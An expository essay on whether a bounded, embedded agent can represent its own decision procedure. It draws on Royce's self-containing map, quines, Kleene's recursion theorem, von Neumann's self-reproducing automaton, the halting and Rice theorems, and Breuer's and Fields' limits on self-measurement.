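# Can a bounded agent represent its own full decision procedure?

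## The question, and what it could mean to represent oneself

A decision procedure is the complete rule by which an agent turns its inputs into an action. A computer program's rule is the program itself, and a person's is whatever happens between seeing the options and settling on one. Textbook decision theory describes an agent that surveys a world, works out what would follow from each available action and takes the best one. When the agent is part of that world, a full survey has to include the agent and the rule by which it is about to choose. Logicians, computability theorists, decision theorists and philosophers of action have all studied how much of that rule an agent with limited memory and time can represent. The answer depends heavily on what "represent" means.

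Whether the difficulty arises depends on whether the agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and his only possible uncertainty is about which game he is playing. He could play just as well without understanding his own mind at all, because no fact about him is a fact about the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, she is smaller than it, and she is made of the same kind of stuff as the rest of it. Her picture of the world is therefore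 incomplete until it includes some account of herself.

Much of the standard theory concerns agents like Alexei, among them AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call such agents decoupled. Their own agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each including the agent and its surroundings, so they must predict their own actions as well as what they will see. Meulemans and colleagues make this change for a practical reason, which is that other agents are forming beliefs about the agent, and it cannot predict them well without considering what they expect it to do.

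### The map of England

Suppose Emmy tries to model her world completely. The world contains Emmy, so her model must include a model of Emmy. Emmy contains the model, so the model of Emmy must include a model of the model, which must include a further model, and the plan sets no stopping point. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece to the survey, describes the problem in terms of size: "An agent can't fit inside its own head," because a self-model complete in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent.

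The philosopher Josiah Royce worked through the same regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay he appended to his Gifford Lectures of 1899. He imagined someone drawing a perfect map of England on a patch of English ground, with a counterpart for every detail of the country's surface, natural or artificial. The map is now one of those details, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without limit. The maps shrink towards a single point, whose position a geometer could calculate. If there were a last map with no map inside it, the original would not be perfect.

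Royce did not regard this as a refutation. He took from the mathematician Richard Dedekind the definition of an infinite system as one whose elements can be paired one to one with the elements of a proper part of it (a part that leaves something out). The whole numbers are an example, because pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches all of them with the even numbers alone. Royce thought that the Self, in its complete expression, was a system of this kind, though not in our psychological life from instant to instant, so the endless maps did not trouble him. But they should trouble anyone who builds an agent out of finitely many parts, because by Dedekind's definition a finite system cannot be paired off with a proper part of itself. If an agent has a thousand memory cells and six hundred of them are set aside for the self-model, the model has too few cells to represent each of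 the thousand with a separate cell.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only a part that matches the whole element by element. Royce himself pointed out that a summary map avoids the regress. If one stroke may stand for a whole series of facts, a map of England lying on English soil need not show itself. He also noted that a finite system can match itself exactly if the image takes up all of it, as when the letters a, b, c, d stand for one another in a different order. In that sense every agent is an exact model of itself, but it has no part left over to consult the model.

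Containing a copy of oneself is also different from containing a recipe for producing one. The preprint *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no finite string contains an exact copy of itself as a proper part. It infers that a self-contained system able to produce its own code must store the code in a compressed form, which another part of the system expands. A recipe can be shorter than what it produces, and Kleene's recursion theorem concerns such recipes.

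How much a self-model has to match also depends on what it is for. Marvin Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) defines an object A* as a model of A, to an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer his questions about A. A man asked how tall he is consults a model of himself. If he is asked what kind of thing he is, he has to describe that model, which requires a model of the model. Further questions can call for further levels, but the levels can end, since a simplified self-model may contain no model of itself. On Minsky's definition, one must therefore specify which questions an agent's self-model has to answer before asking whether it is complete.

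### Two buttons

Take a program that faces two buttons, with a number above each for the coins it pays.

1. Read the number above the left button and store it in cell A.
2. Read the number above the right button and store it in cell B.
3. If A is greater than B, press left and stop.
4. Otherwise, press right and stop.

These lines are the program's whole decision procedure. Someone who claims that such a program represents its own decision procedure might mean that it holds its source code, holds its complete running state, has a correct forecast of its next action, or can prove its own reasoning sound.

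To hold its source code, the program would need to store the text of its own lines in memory, where it could inspect them. The four lines above don't do this. The program would need more lines to store and use the text, and the text would have to include those lines too.

The idea that one program can read another goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* of 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, a tape of squares that each hold one symbol or none, and a finite table of rules. Each rule has the form "in this state, on reading this symbol, print that symbol, move one square or stay put, and go into that state." Turing encoded this table as a number. In his code, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, state number *i* becomes a D followed by *i* A's, and symbol number *j* becomes a D followed by *j* C's. Each character then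 becomes a digit, with A as 1, C as 2, D as 3, R (for a move to the right) as 5, and the semicolon that opens a rule as 7. The rule "in state 1, on reading symbol 0, print symbol 0, move right and go into state 2" becomes ;DADDRDAA, or 731335311. A whole program becomes a longer number of the same sort, which a machine can copy, search or compare with another.

Turing used this to design a universal machine, a fixed machine that runs any program it finds on its tape. One region of the tape holds the program's rules, and another holds a record of its progress. The universal machine looks up the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. A programmer can put any number on the tape, so a programmer can give a program its own text. Whether the program could obtain its text without that help is a separate question.

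The entries in that record are what Turing called complete configurations: all the symbols on the tape, the position of the square under the reading head, and the machine's internal state. A complete configuration is the machine's running state, and together with the rules it determines everything the machine will do from then on. For the button program, with 3 above the left button and 7 above the right, the running state just before line 3 is that A contains 3, B contains 7, and line 3 comes next. The running state changes at every step, unlike the source code, which stays the same from one run to another. To hold all of its running state, the program would need an extra cell, C, to record what A and B contain and which line comes next. But C would then be part of the memory, so a complete record would also have to cover the contents of C, which leads to the same regress as in Royce's maps.

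Minsky distinguished between a machine that holds a full description of itself, one that analyses each of its steps while taking it, and one that examines a recording of an earlier state. He did not reach the same conclusion about all three.

A forecast is another kind of self-representation. Before line 3 runs, some cell contains the word "right", and the program then presses right. Anyone with the source code and the inputs can find the action by running the program, but a program that forecasts itself this way gets its forecast no sooner than its action, unless there is a shortcut. With two agents, the method can fail altogether. MIRI observes that if each runs the other's computation to see what the other will do, they enter an infinite loop.

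A forecast may also change what it predicts. MIRI's example is a road under construction, whose builders will see any map of the final route and deliberately build a different one. Any such map will be false, whatever its size and even if it doesn't contain a picture of itself.

The halting problem also sets a general limit on reading behaviour off a program's text. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always answer correctly whether that program would eventually stop on that input. One could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's answer is about D itself, and D's behaviour makes that answer wrong. So H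 cannot exist. The proof rules out a single method that works for every program and every input, but it is still possible to tell whether some particular programs stop. The button program, for example, stops after at most four lines.

A proof that one's own reasoning is sound concerns the thinking that leads to an action. A modified version of the program looks for a proof instead of comparing two numbers. It presses left if, within a million steps, it finds a proof that left pays more, and otherwise it presses right. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it, and it can search for proofs by going through all possible texts in order of length. MIRI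 likens logic to a tree that grows from the seed of its axioms. The tree never finishes growing, and an agent that reasons in the theory never finishes deriving the consequences of its own beliefs.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Since numbers can encode texts, a theory about numbers can contain statements about its own proofs. For any statement P, it contains the statement "this theory proves P", which logicians write □P. To fully establish that its own reasoning is sound, the program would have to prove, for every P, that if □P then P. For example, it would have to prove that if there is a proof that left pays more, then left does pay more. The programmer may be quite certain of this, but Löb's theorem restricts when the program can prove it inside the same theory.

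An agent can have one of these without the others. A man who orders the same coffee every morning can predict his order without knowing what his neurons are doing, and a program might carry a full copy of its source code without using it to predict anything.

### What "bounded" adds

Turing gave his machines an endless tape and unlimited running time, so that no function would count as uncomputable just because the machine ran out of memory or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some functions that are computable in this sense might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A bounded agent has a fixed amount of memory and must act by a deadline. If it bases its actions on proofs, it can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

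These limits affect what can be decided as well as how quickly. Consider a machine whose entire running state fits into 20 bits and which receives no further input. It has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible running states. If it has not stopped after that many steps, it has been in some state twice, and since each state determines the next, it will loop forever. No method can solve the halting problem for every program, but an outside observer with a large enough counter can solve it for this machine by waiting. The machine itself cannot do this if its task occupies all 20 bits, because it has no memory left for the counter.

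The bound on proofs matters even when the proofs are short. An alphabet of 50 signs gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of a hundred signs, and a proof of anything interesting is usually longer than that. Searching more cleverly than trying the strings in order helps a great deal, but some limit remains. When the button program stops searching after its million steps and presses right, it has not shown that left yields no more than right, or even that no proof to the contrary exists.

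## A program that contains its own source code

A program can print its own text, even though storing that text seems to lead to the same regress as Royce's maps. If the button program stored its own text, the lines that stored it would be part of the text too. The following line of Python code prints itself exactly, with no input and without opening the file that contains it.

```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
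```

The semicolon after the closing quotation mark separates two instructions. The first stores the 16-character text `s=%r;print(s%%s)` under the name `s`. The text looks like a program, but Python treats it as data and does not run it because it is in quotation marks.

The other instruction, `print(s%s)`, builds a new text and then prints it. In Python, a percent sign between a text and a value fills the value into a gap in the text. Here `s` is both the text and the value, so Python fills `s` into itself. The gap is the mark `%r`, which calls for the value with quotation marks around it, and the mark `%%` stands for a single percent sign. Python works through `s` from left to right:

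| Piece of `s` | What Python writes |
|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| `;print(s%%s)` | `;print(s%s)` |

The pieces on the right join to form the 31 characters of the original line. The program uses one stored text twice, as a pattern for its instructions and as the quoted data those instructions work on. Because the quotation is made from that same text, the program needs no further text to describe it, and the regress stops. Programmers call such a program a quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter coined in honour of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

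The same trick works without Python's formatting marks. Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, carries it out in 1#, a language whose programs and data both consist of the two symbols 1 and #. He writes a program called diag, which takes any text x and outputs commands that write x, followed by x itself. He then runs diag on its own text, which produces a program consisting of commands that write diag, followed by diag itself. When this program runs, the commands put the text of diag into memory, and diag then outputs commands that write diag, followed by the text of diag, which is the whole program again.

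### Kleene's theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do anything computable with its own text, including printing it. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved the result in two lines at the end of a section of a short paper. Kleene needed it on the next page for a theorem about notations for infinite ordinal numbers.

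Since a program's text can be encoded as a number, one program can be an input to another. Write φ_e(y) for the output of program e on input y. If the program never stops on that input, φ_e(y) has no value, and an equals sign between two such expressions means that they have the same value or that neither has one. Kleene's second recursion theorem then reads:

For every computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e such that φ_e(y) = Q(e, y) for every y.

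Q is a task with two inputs, the text x of a program and an ordinary input y. The theorem guarantees that there is a program that takes only y and does what Q would do given y and that program's own text as x.

The proof relies on another of Kleene's results, the s-m-n theorem, which is about fixing some of a program's inputs in advance. Here m, the number of inputs fixed, and n, the number left open, are both 1. By the theorem, there is a computable function s that takes a two-input program x and a value z and returns a one-input program. If k = s(x, z), then φ_k(y) = φ_x(z, y) for every y. For example, if x reads two numbers and prints the larger, s(x, 5) is a program that reads one number and prints the larger of that number and 5.

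In *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, Jones (2013) shows that the function s can fix the first input of a program x with two simple edits. It deletes the instruction that reads the input and adds one that sets it to the chosen value. Because s edits the text of x without running it, s always finishes, even when x would run for ever.

Kleene's proof has three steps.

1. Consider the function that takes x and y to Q(s(x, x), y). To compute it, take the program x, fill in x's own text as its first input, and hand the result to Q together with y. Both s and Q are computable, so some program computes this function. Call it p. Then φ_p(x, y) = Q(s(x, x), y) for every x and y.
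2. Let e = s(p, p), which is p with its own text filled in as its first input.
3. Run e on any input y. By the s-m-n theorem, φ_e(y) = φ_p(p, y). By the definition of p, φ_p(p, y) = Q(s(p, p), y). But s(p, p) is e, so φ_e(y) = Q(e, y).

The proof is not circular, because the text of p is complete before anyone fills it in, and e is constructed only in the second step. The program e has the same structure as the Python line. Its instructions come from p, and its quoted data is the copy of p that s inserts. According to Moschovakis, the proof has always struck readers as too short and tricky. When some of Kleene's students asked how he had found it, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just fiddled around with the s-m-n property.

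Different choices of Q give different programs, several of which Jones describes.

| Q(x, y) | What the program e does |
|---|---|
| x | Prints its own text, whatever the input |
| 1 if y is the same text as x, otherwise 0 | Recognises its own text |
| y | Returns its input, after assembling a copy of itself that it never uses |
| The output of program y on input x | Runs any program it receives, with its own text as the input |

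The theorem also applies to programs written without self-reference in mind. Let *a* be any program, and let Q(x, y) be φ_a(y), which ignores x. The resulting e behaves exactly as *a* does and also has its own text available. An agent can therefore hold its source code without losing any ability, although it may become longer and slower.

Hartley Rogers proved a closely related version about rewriting programs. Let f be any computable method that turns each program into some program, and let Q(x, y) be the output of f(x) on y. Kleene's theorem then gives a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), so no method of rewriting changes the behaviour of every program. The text of e and f(e) may still differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives the example of an f that adds 1 to a program's number. Some program therefore behaves exactly like the next one in the numbering, even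 though their numbers differ.

None of this requires a powerful computer. Jones points out that the proof never uses a universal machine. He carries out the construction in TINY, a language with no tests or loops, in which every program runs for a fixed time whatever its input. So a bounded agent can contain its own source code, as long as it has room for the added length.

### The cost in length and time

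If the button program's two numbers are already in A and B when it starts, its decision takes 33 characters of Python:

```python
print("left" if A>B else "right")
```

One way to give it its own source code is to keep a quoted copy of the decision beside the working one:

```python
t='t=%r;source=t%%t;print("left" if A>B else "right")';source=t%t;print("left" if A>B else "right")
```

By the time this program chooses a button, the variable `source` contains all 99 characters of the line. The decision appears twice, so if it is n characters long and contains nothing that needs special treatment inside quotation marks, the program is 2n + 33 characters long.

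The alternative is to store the decision once, as data, and pass it to an interpreter. Python's command `exec` runs a text as a program:

```python
t='source="t=%r;exec(t)"%t;print("left" if A>B else "right")';exec(t)
```

Again `source` ends up containing the complete line, which is now 69 characters long. In general, the length is n + 36. For a decision of 10,000 characters, the doubled program takes 20,033 characters and the interpreted one 10,036. The count leaves out `exec` itself, which is part of Python. On a bare machine the program would have to include its own interpreter, but that would be the same length for every task, so the extra length would still be constant.

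The interpreted version also shows why the argument from Royce's maps does not apply. The text stored in `t` has 57 characters, too few to contain a copy of the 69-character line, but it contains a rule for producing the other 12. Assembling `source` takes additional memory, so if memory is short, the program can instead compute any single character of its text from `t` when needed.

If a programmer edits the working half of the doubled program so that it presses right when A is greater, but forgets to edit the quoted half, the program will act on one rule while `source` contains another. This can't happen in the interpreted version, because the program builds its description from the same text that Python runs. That description can still be incomplete if someone adds an instruction after `exec(t)`. Kleene's theorem guarantees an accurate copy in the program that the proof constructs, but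 not in edited versions of that program.

The length of a quoted copy depends on the language. In Moss's 1#, the command that writes a 1 is two symbols long and the command that writes a # is three, so a self-writing program made from diag is between three and four times as long as diag. Jones represents programs as linked structures in which repeated parts can point to the same stored copy, so a program built by Kleene's method may take up much less room in memory than it does on paper.

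Self-description also takes time. Jones tested Moss's construction with a step counter and found that, for a small task, the program took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to copy itself before it read its input. The copying time does not grow with the input. *Resource Bounded Unprovability of Computational Lower Bounds* makes the same point about the time a program needs to read its own code. But the delay could matter to an agent with a close deadline.

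Jones and three colleagues had encountered a much worse case in 1989. They used Kleene's theorem to compute factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) with a program that ran its own text on the next smaller number. Each run required an interpreter, and the text it interpreted contained the interpreter, so computing the factorial of n required n nested interpreters and took exponential time. They solved the problem by adding a constant to the language, written \*, whose value is the text of the program currently running. An interpreter already holds that text, so it can supply it directly. The factorial program then ran in linear time, but every program in the language now had to run under an interpreter.

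### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine like itself. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, this seems impossible because a factory ought to be more complex than what it makes, so a factory that made factories would have to be more complex than itself.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes von Neumann's set-up from Arthur Burks's 1966 edition of his work. Von Neumann imagined a large container in which a practically unlimited supply of each kind of elementary part floated, and an automaton that could pick up and assemble the parts. He concluded that a self-reproducing automaton needs both a working machine and a tape that holds a description of that machine.

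The machine uses the tape twice. It follows the description to build a new machine out of loose parts, and it copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, then attaches the copy to the new machine. The tape describes only the machine, so it does not have to contain a description of a tape. A quine also uses its stored text twice, as a pattern for producing its instructions and as text to copy into the quotation. Cells use DNA in both ways too, as instructions for making proteins and as a molecule to copy.

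Von Neumann thought that such machines had a critical size. An automaton below it could build only simpler automata, while one above it could build automata at least as complex as itself. He had no exact definition of complexity, and the recursion theorem does not supply one. But the theorem and his design together show that self-reproduction does not require an infinite description.

### A complete theory of oneself

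In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016), the physicist Karl Svozil uses the recursion theorem to make a broader claim, that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. His proof starts with the function that returns its first input and ignores its second. By the s-m-n theorem, some computable function r turns any number y into a program that outputs y whatever its input. By the recursion theorem, there is a number n₀ for which the programs n₀ and r(n₀) behave alike, so program n₀ always outputs n₀. Svozil takes this number to be the system's complete description of itself.

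He cautions that finding such a theory is a different problem from containing it, and that no general method can infer a system's rule from its behaviour. Even a system that contains the theory cannot predict everything it will do, because of the halting problem. He adds that a system that measures its own physical state will generally change that state.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to programs, which is narrower than the word "system" suggests. The number n₀ describes a program, and it determines the program's behaviour only in combination with the rules by which the machine runs programs. A physical computer running program n₀ also has circuits, a temperature and a current memory state, none of which appear in n₀. Svozil has shown that a universal machine can run a program that produces a complete description of itself, so an agent can represent its decision procedure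 as a text. His point about inference also matters, because program n₀ does not discover its number by observing itself. The number is correct because of how the program was constructed, and an agent constructed in some other way has no general method of working out its source code by observing its own behaviour.

### What the text leaves out

A program can contain its own source code without representing its running state, and representing that state has separate limits. The gap between code and state is wider for systems that learn. A short program may specify how a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that connect its parts, but the network's choices depend mostly on their learned values. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that a language model's description of itself cover its learned parameters and the mechanisms that run them, possibly in compressed form. They find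 no evidence that current models have such complete access.

A program can also have access to its whole text but get no information from it about its behaviour. Let Q(x, y) be the output of program x on input y. Kleene's theorem yields a program e whose output on y is Q(e, y). Every program meets this condition, so it does not determine what e will do. Jones observes that the program constructed in the proof runs for ever, because it assembles its text and starts to interpret it, and each interpreted copy does the same without reaching an answer.

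Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, turns this into a general limit. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every program, given its text, whether it has the property.

No checker can decide from the text of every program whether it outputs "left" when the buttons show 3 and 7, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result and then outputs "left". This program outputs "left" if *a* stops on *i*, and outputs nothing otherwise. Since we can write *t* without running *a*, we could use the checker's answer about *t* to determine whether *a* stops on *i*. The same argument works for other properties of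 behaviour if *t* ends by running a program that has the property instead of outputting "left". (If programs that never stop already have the property, the argument uses its opposite.) Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, instead derives Rice's theorem from the recursion theorem, using a program that makes the checker's answer about it wrong.

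Rice's theorem still allows a program to have a correct belief about its own behaviour. Every method fails on some program, but which program it fails on may depend on the method. For a single yes-or-no question about a single program, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and a one-line program can print the correct answer. The difficulty is having good grounds for choosing that answer. A program's text often provides them, as the button program's text does for the question of whether it stops.

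A program can draw the same kind of conclusion about itself. In a language where every loop must run a number of times fixed before it begins, all programs stop. The language cannot express its own universal machine, but it allows inputs to be filled in, which is all that Kleene's proof requires. A program in the language can therefore obtain its own text, check that all its loops are of the permitted kind, and correctly report that it will stop. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the check depends only on how the program is written and cannot identify the many programs that stop but use other kinds of loop.

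Some questions with a deadline also fall outside the theorem's scope. Two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds, so "stops within a million steps" is not a property of what a program computes. Jones lists it as something one can always decide, given the program, its input and the number of steps. The obvious method is to run the program for a million steps and see whether it stops. A bounded agent can do this with another program if it has enough time and memory.

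## A machine that records or simulates its own running state

A program can hold its own source code because a short text can contain a rule for producing a longer one. Its running state is harder to record, because the rest of memory can change while the record stays the same.

If a machine with 8 bits of memory sets aside 3 of them for a self-model, the whole memory has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, but the self-model has only 2³ = 8 possible contents. If the model contains 101, the other five bits may be anything from 00000 to 11111, so 32 running states share that content. The machine must draw the same conclusions about itself from the model in all 32 states. In general, a machine with N bits of memory, m of them in a self-model, has 2ᴺ running states, and each content of the model is compatible with 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ of them. Enlarging the model to 7 of the 8 bits still leaves two possible states for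 each content, and the machine then has only one bit left for its work.

These figures assume that the machine can reach all 256 states, and many machines can't. Let R be the set of states that the machine can reach. A complete self-model is possible exactly when no two states in R have the same model bits but different remaining bits. Anyone who knows R can then work out the whole running state from the model bits. If two states in R have the same model bits but differ elsewhere, no choice of code for the model can distinguish them.

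Some machines meet this condition with a very small model. Suppose a machine has a thousand one-bit cells, ten of which form the self-model, and at most one of the other 990 ever contains a 1. Those 990 cells can be all zeros or have a single 1 in any of 990 places, which gives 991 possible arrangements. The ten cells can hold 1,024 different numbers, enough to give each arrangement its own. They need no separate record of themselves, because the number that identifies the arrangement is also what they contain. A hundredth of the memory can therefore record the state of the whole machine.

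But although this machine has a thousand cells, it can be in only 991 states, fewer than a machine with ten unrestricted bits. Every complete self-model imposes a similar limit. If the model has m bits, R can contain at most 2ᵐ states, so the rest of the memory can only repeat or rearrange what the model already contains. The machine must also move the 1 and change the number in the same step. If it moves the 1 first, it passes through states in which the number is out of date, and the condition fails once R includes them.

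### The fractal reply

A fractal such as the Sierpinski triangle contains exact copies of itself, so someone might object that an agent could too. To draw the figure, one divides a triangle into four equal triangles, removes the middle one, and repeats this on each remaining triangle without end. Each corner of the finished figure is an exact copy of the whole at half the size.

The finished figure has infinitely many levels, which makes it one of Dedekind's infinite systems, like Royce's map. If the drawing stops after three rounds, the figure has 27 small triangles but each corner has only 9. Each corner matches the whole figure after two rounds, so it lacks the last level of detail.

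Even so, someone who has one corner of the finite drawing and knows the rule can reconstruct the rest, because the rule allows only one such drawing. R therefore has a single member, and a self-model of zero bits would be complete. If each of the 18 small triangles outside the corner could instead be black or white, depending on what a machine had to store, the same corner would be compatible with 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different drawings. A fractal can contain a copy of itself because it stores nothing beyond its rule, but an agent needs memory that it can change one piece at a time.

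### Simulating the whole run

Time imposes a similar limit. Suppose a program must simulate its whole run before it answers, and that run takes T steps. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation takes at least T steps, and answering takes at least one more. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number, so the program never answers. A faster processor doesn't help, because it speeds up the run and the simulation equally.

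The argument applies only to a program that works through its run one step at a time. If the program could work out ten steps at once, T would only have to be at least T/10 + 1, which is easy to satisfy. Some programs have such shortcuts. A program that processes 10,000 records at 50 steps each can multiply the two numbers, add the few steps for this calculation, and report the exact length of its run before it opens the first record. This calculation gives T without showing what the program's memory will contain during the run.

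Without a shortcut, a machine that simulates itself falls further behind as it runs. If simulating one step takes ten, the simulation reaches step 100 after 1,000 steps and step 1,000 after 10,000, so the lag grows from 900 steps to 9,000. Svozil notes in *Physical Unknowables* that the philosopher Karl Popper discussed a literary version of this problem in 1950. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, writing his autobiography, finds that the two volumes he can publish in a year cover much less than a year of his life. If he lived forever, he would eventually describe any given day, but a bounded agent has only a limited amount of time.

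Svozil also quotes David Wolpert's stronger claim that the universe cannot contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does. Wolpert's later *Physical limits of inference* (2007) derives limits on error-free prediction that hold whatever the laws of physics are. Both results concern guaranteed correctness, which an agent often doesn't need.

A machine can, for example, copy its working memory into a reserved area and examine the copy later. The copy takes up as much room as the memory it covers, omits the reserved area, and may be out of date one step later, but it is still useful. Suppose the machine whose task fills all 20 bits of its memory gets another 20 bits for a snapshot, a counter to time the snapshots, and circuits to compare each new working state with the latest snapshot. It takes snapshots after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. If the task receives no input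 and falls into a five-step loop at step 100, the snapshot from step 128 will match the working state at step 133. The machine can then correctly report that its task will never finish, long before it has run for 1,048,576 steps.

A coarse simulation saves time by leaving out detail. If the number of steps per record varied, the program with 10,000 records could track only the number left and the average time per record. It could then estimate when it would finish, but not what its memory would contain then. The simulation could also omit itself, if running it had little effect on the rest of the program. A forecast that changes the program's next action creates a different problem, which a faster simulation alone does not solve.

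### Observers inside the system they measure

The physicist and philosopher Thomas Breuer reached a similar limit without counting bits. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), he proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

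Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains the idea behind the proof. The proof assumes that the observer is only part of the system, with fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole, and that whatever the observer learns from a measurement appears in its own state. Each state of the whole system determines a state of the observer, which Mayburov calls the restricted state. Because the whole can vary in ways the observer does not, some different states of the whole have the same restricted state. The observer then has the same memories and instrument readings in either case, so it cannot tell which of these states the system is in.

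In the 8-bit machine, the three model bits are the observer, and 32 states of the machine share each restricted state. But Breuer's argument requires only that something outside the observer could have been different while the observer stayed the same, so it also applies to an observer with infinite memory. Royce's map may have as many details as England, but if a stone in Cornwall can move without changing the map, the map cannot show where the stone is now. As with the bits, the only exception is a system in which nothing outside the observer varies independently of it.

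According to *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), the theorem implies only that there is at least one pair of states the observer cannot tell apart. The observer may be able to distinguish many others. The theorem concerns present states, so it does not by itself rule out an accurate record of an earlier one. In a finite machine, however, m bits are still too few to give each earlier state of all N bits a separate record.

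Breuer applies his result to quantum physics and concludes that an observer cannot measure the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) correlations between itself and an outside system. These correlations belong to the joint state of the two systems and do not appear in the state of either one alone. A second observer, outside both systems, could measure them.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, gives a different proof that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. It is a diagonal argument, like the one that ruled out the halting checker H by constructing a program to contradict it. Aerts calls an observer perfect with respect to a yes-or-no property if its answer is right whatever state the observed system is in. He also requires that the observer can swap its "yes" and "no" answers to test for the absence of the property. Suppose the property is the observer's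 own perfection in observing some feature of itself. With its answers swapped, the observer would have to answer "no" to report that it was not perfect. But that answer would be correct, which would make the observation perfect, so the answer should have been "yes".

A second observer could check the first, but Aerts points out that it would face the same problem about itself. His proof depends on an unusual property, the accuracy of the observer's own observations, and on the requirement that the answers can be exchanged. An agent that only wanted to know the contents of its memory might not care about such a property. Breuer's argument still applies to that agent, because the states the agent cannot tell apart may differ in a single ordinary bit.

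### Whether self-knowledge is confabulation

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) go much further in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, arguing that any physical system is limited to heuristic models of its own processes, that it cannot test those models, and that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". To confabulate is to invent an explanation without realising it.

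Fields and colleagues describe a system and its environment exchanging information across a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, the system needs a physical standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. They call this standard a quantum reference frame. A frame that reads m bits at the boundary must relate those bits to one another, which takes more than m bits of internal machinery unless m is very small.

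Their Theorem 1 states that a system cannot use a frame to determine that frame's size, how many bits it reads, or its complete input–output function (the output it would give for every possible input). The system also cannot use the frame to determine these things about its other frames, and one component cannot determine them about another.

The proof begins by comparing the number of bits a frame reads with the number it consists of. Suppose a frame consists of 40 bits but reads only 10. It has access to too few bits to count all of its own parts, so it cannot determine its size. Without its size it cannot specify its own architecture, and therefore cannot specify how many bits it reads or what function it computes from them. Fields and colleagues argue that the frame also cannot access all the bits that other frames read.

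The frame lacks access to its parts, though, not room for the answer. Ten bits can store any number up to 1,023, so the frame could contain the number 40, but it couldn't have found that number by inspecting its parts one at a time.

Fields and colleagues compare their theorem with one that Edward Moore published in 1956 about black boxes, devices that an observer can study only by supplying inputs and recording outputs. On their account, Moore showed that no finite series of such tests can determine the function a black box computes. For example, one box may repeat every input for ever, while another repeats its first thousand inputs and then outputs only zeros. A thousand tests cannot distinguish them, and for any longer series there is a box that changes its behaviour after the series ends. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) uses Moore's theorem to argue that an observer cannot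 even establish where a black box ends, because finite observation never proves that anything else is independent of the box.

Fields and colleagues hold that a system that experiments on itself is in the same position as Moore's observer. Citing Rice's theorem, they add that the system could not in general work out how one of its frames behaves even if it were given a program for that frame. But Moore's result depends on what the observer knows beforehand. A box with only eight internal states could not count to a thousand, so an observer who knew that the box being tested had eight could rule out the second box after far fewer tests. A designer can give a system this kind of information about itself.

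The main difficulty for the conclusion about confabulation is that a designer can give a system a description of itself. A thermometer cannot measure its own range, but its manufacturer can test it and print the correct range on the case. Similarly, a program constructed by Kleene's method contains its exact source code without having measured anything. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have self-models. Their theorem rules out constructing or confirming a complete one by observation. This does not show that every self-model is heuristic, let alone made up, unless self-observation is the only way to get one.

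Even with the theorem, such a program cannot in practice fully confirm that its built-in description is still correct. If a fault alters the instructions but not the description, the two may still agree on every input the program tries. A single wrong output is enough to show that they differ, but no finite number of successful tests will prove the description correct.

One of their examples is also questionable. A control bit switches a neural network between training, when its parameters change, and ordinary processing, when they do not. Fields and colleagues hold that the network cannot represent which mode it is in. They argue that sending it the control bit would have no effect because the bit is constant within each mode. But the bit differs between modes, so an engineer could connect it to the network's output so that the network reports its mode correctly. The network would get this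 information through the wiring, without inspecting its own processing.

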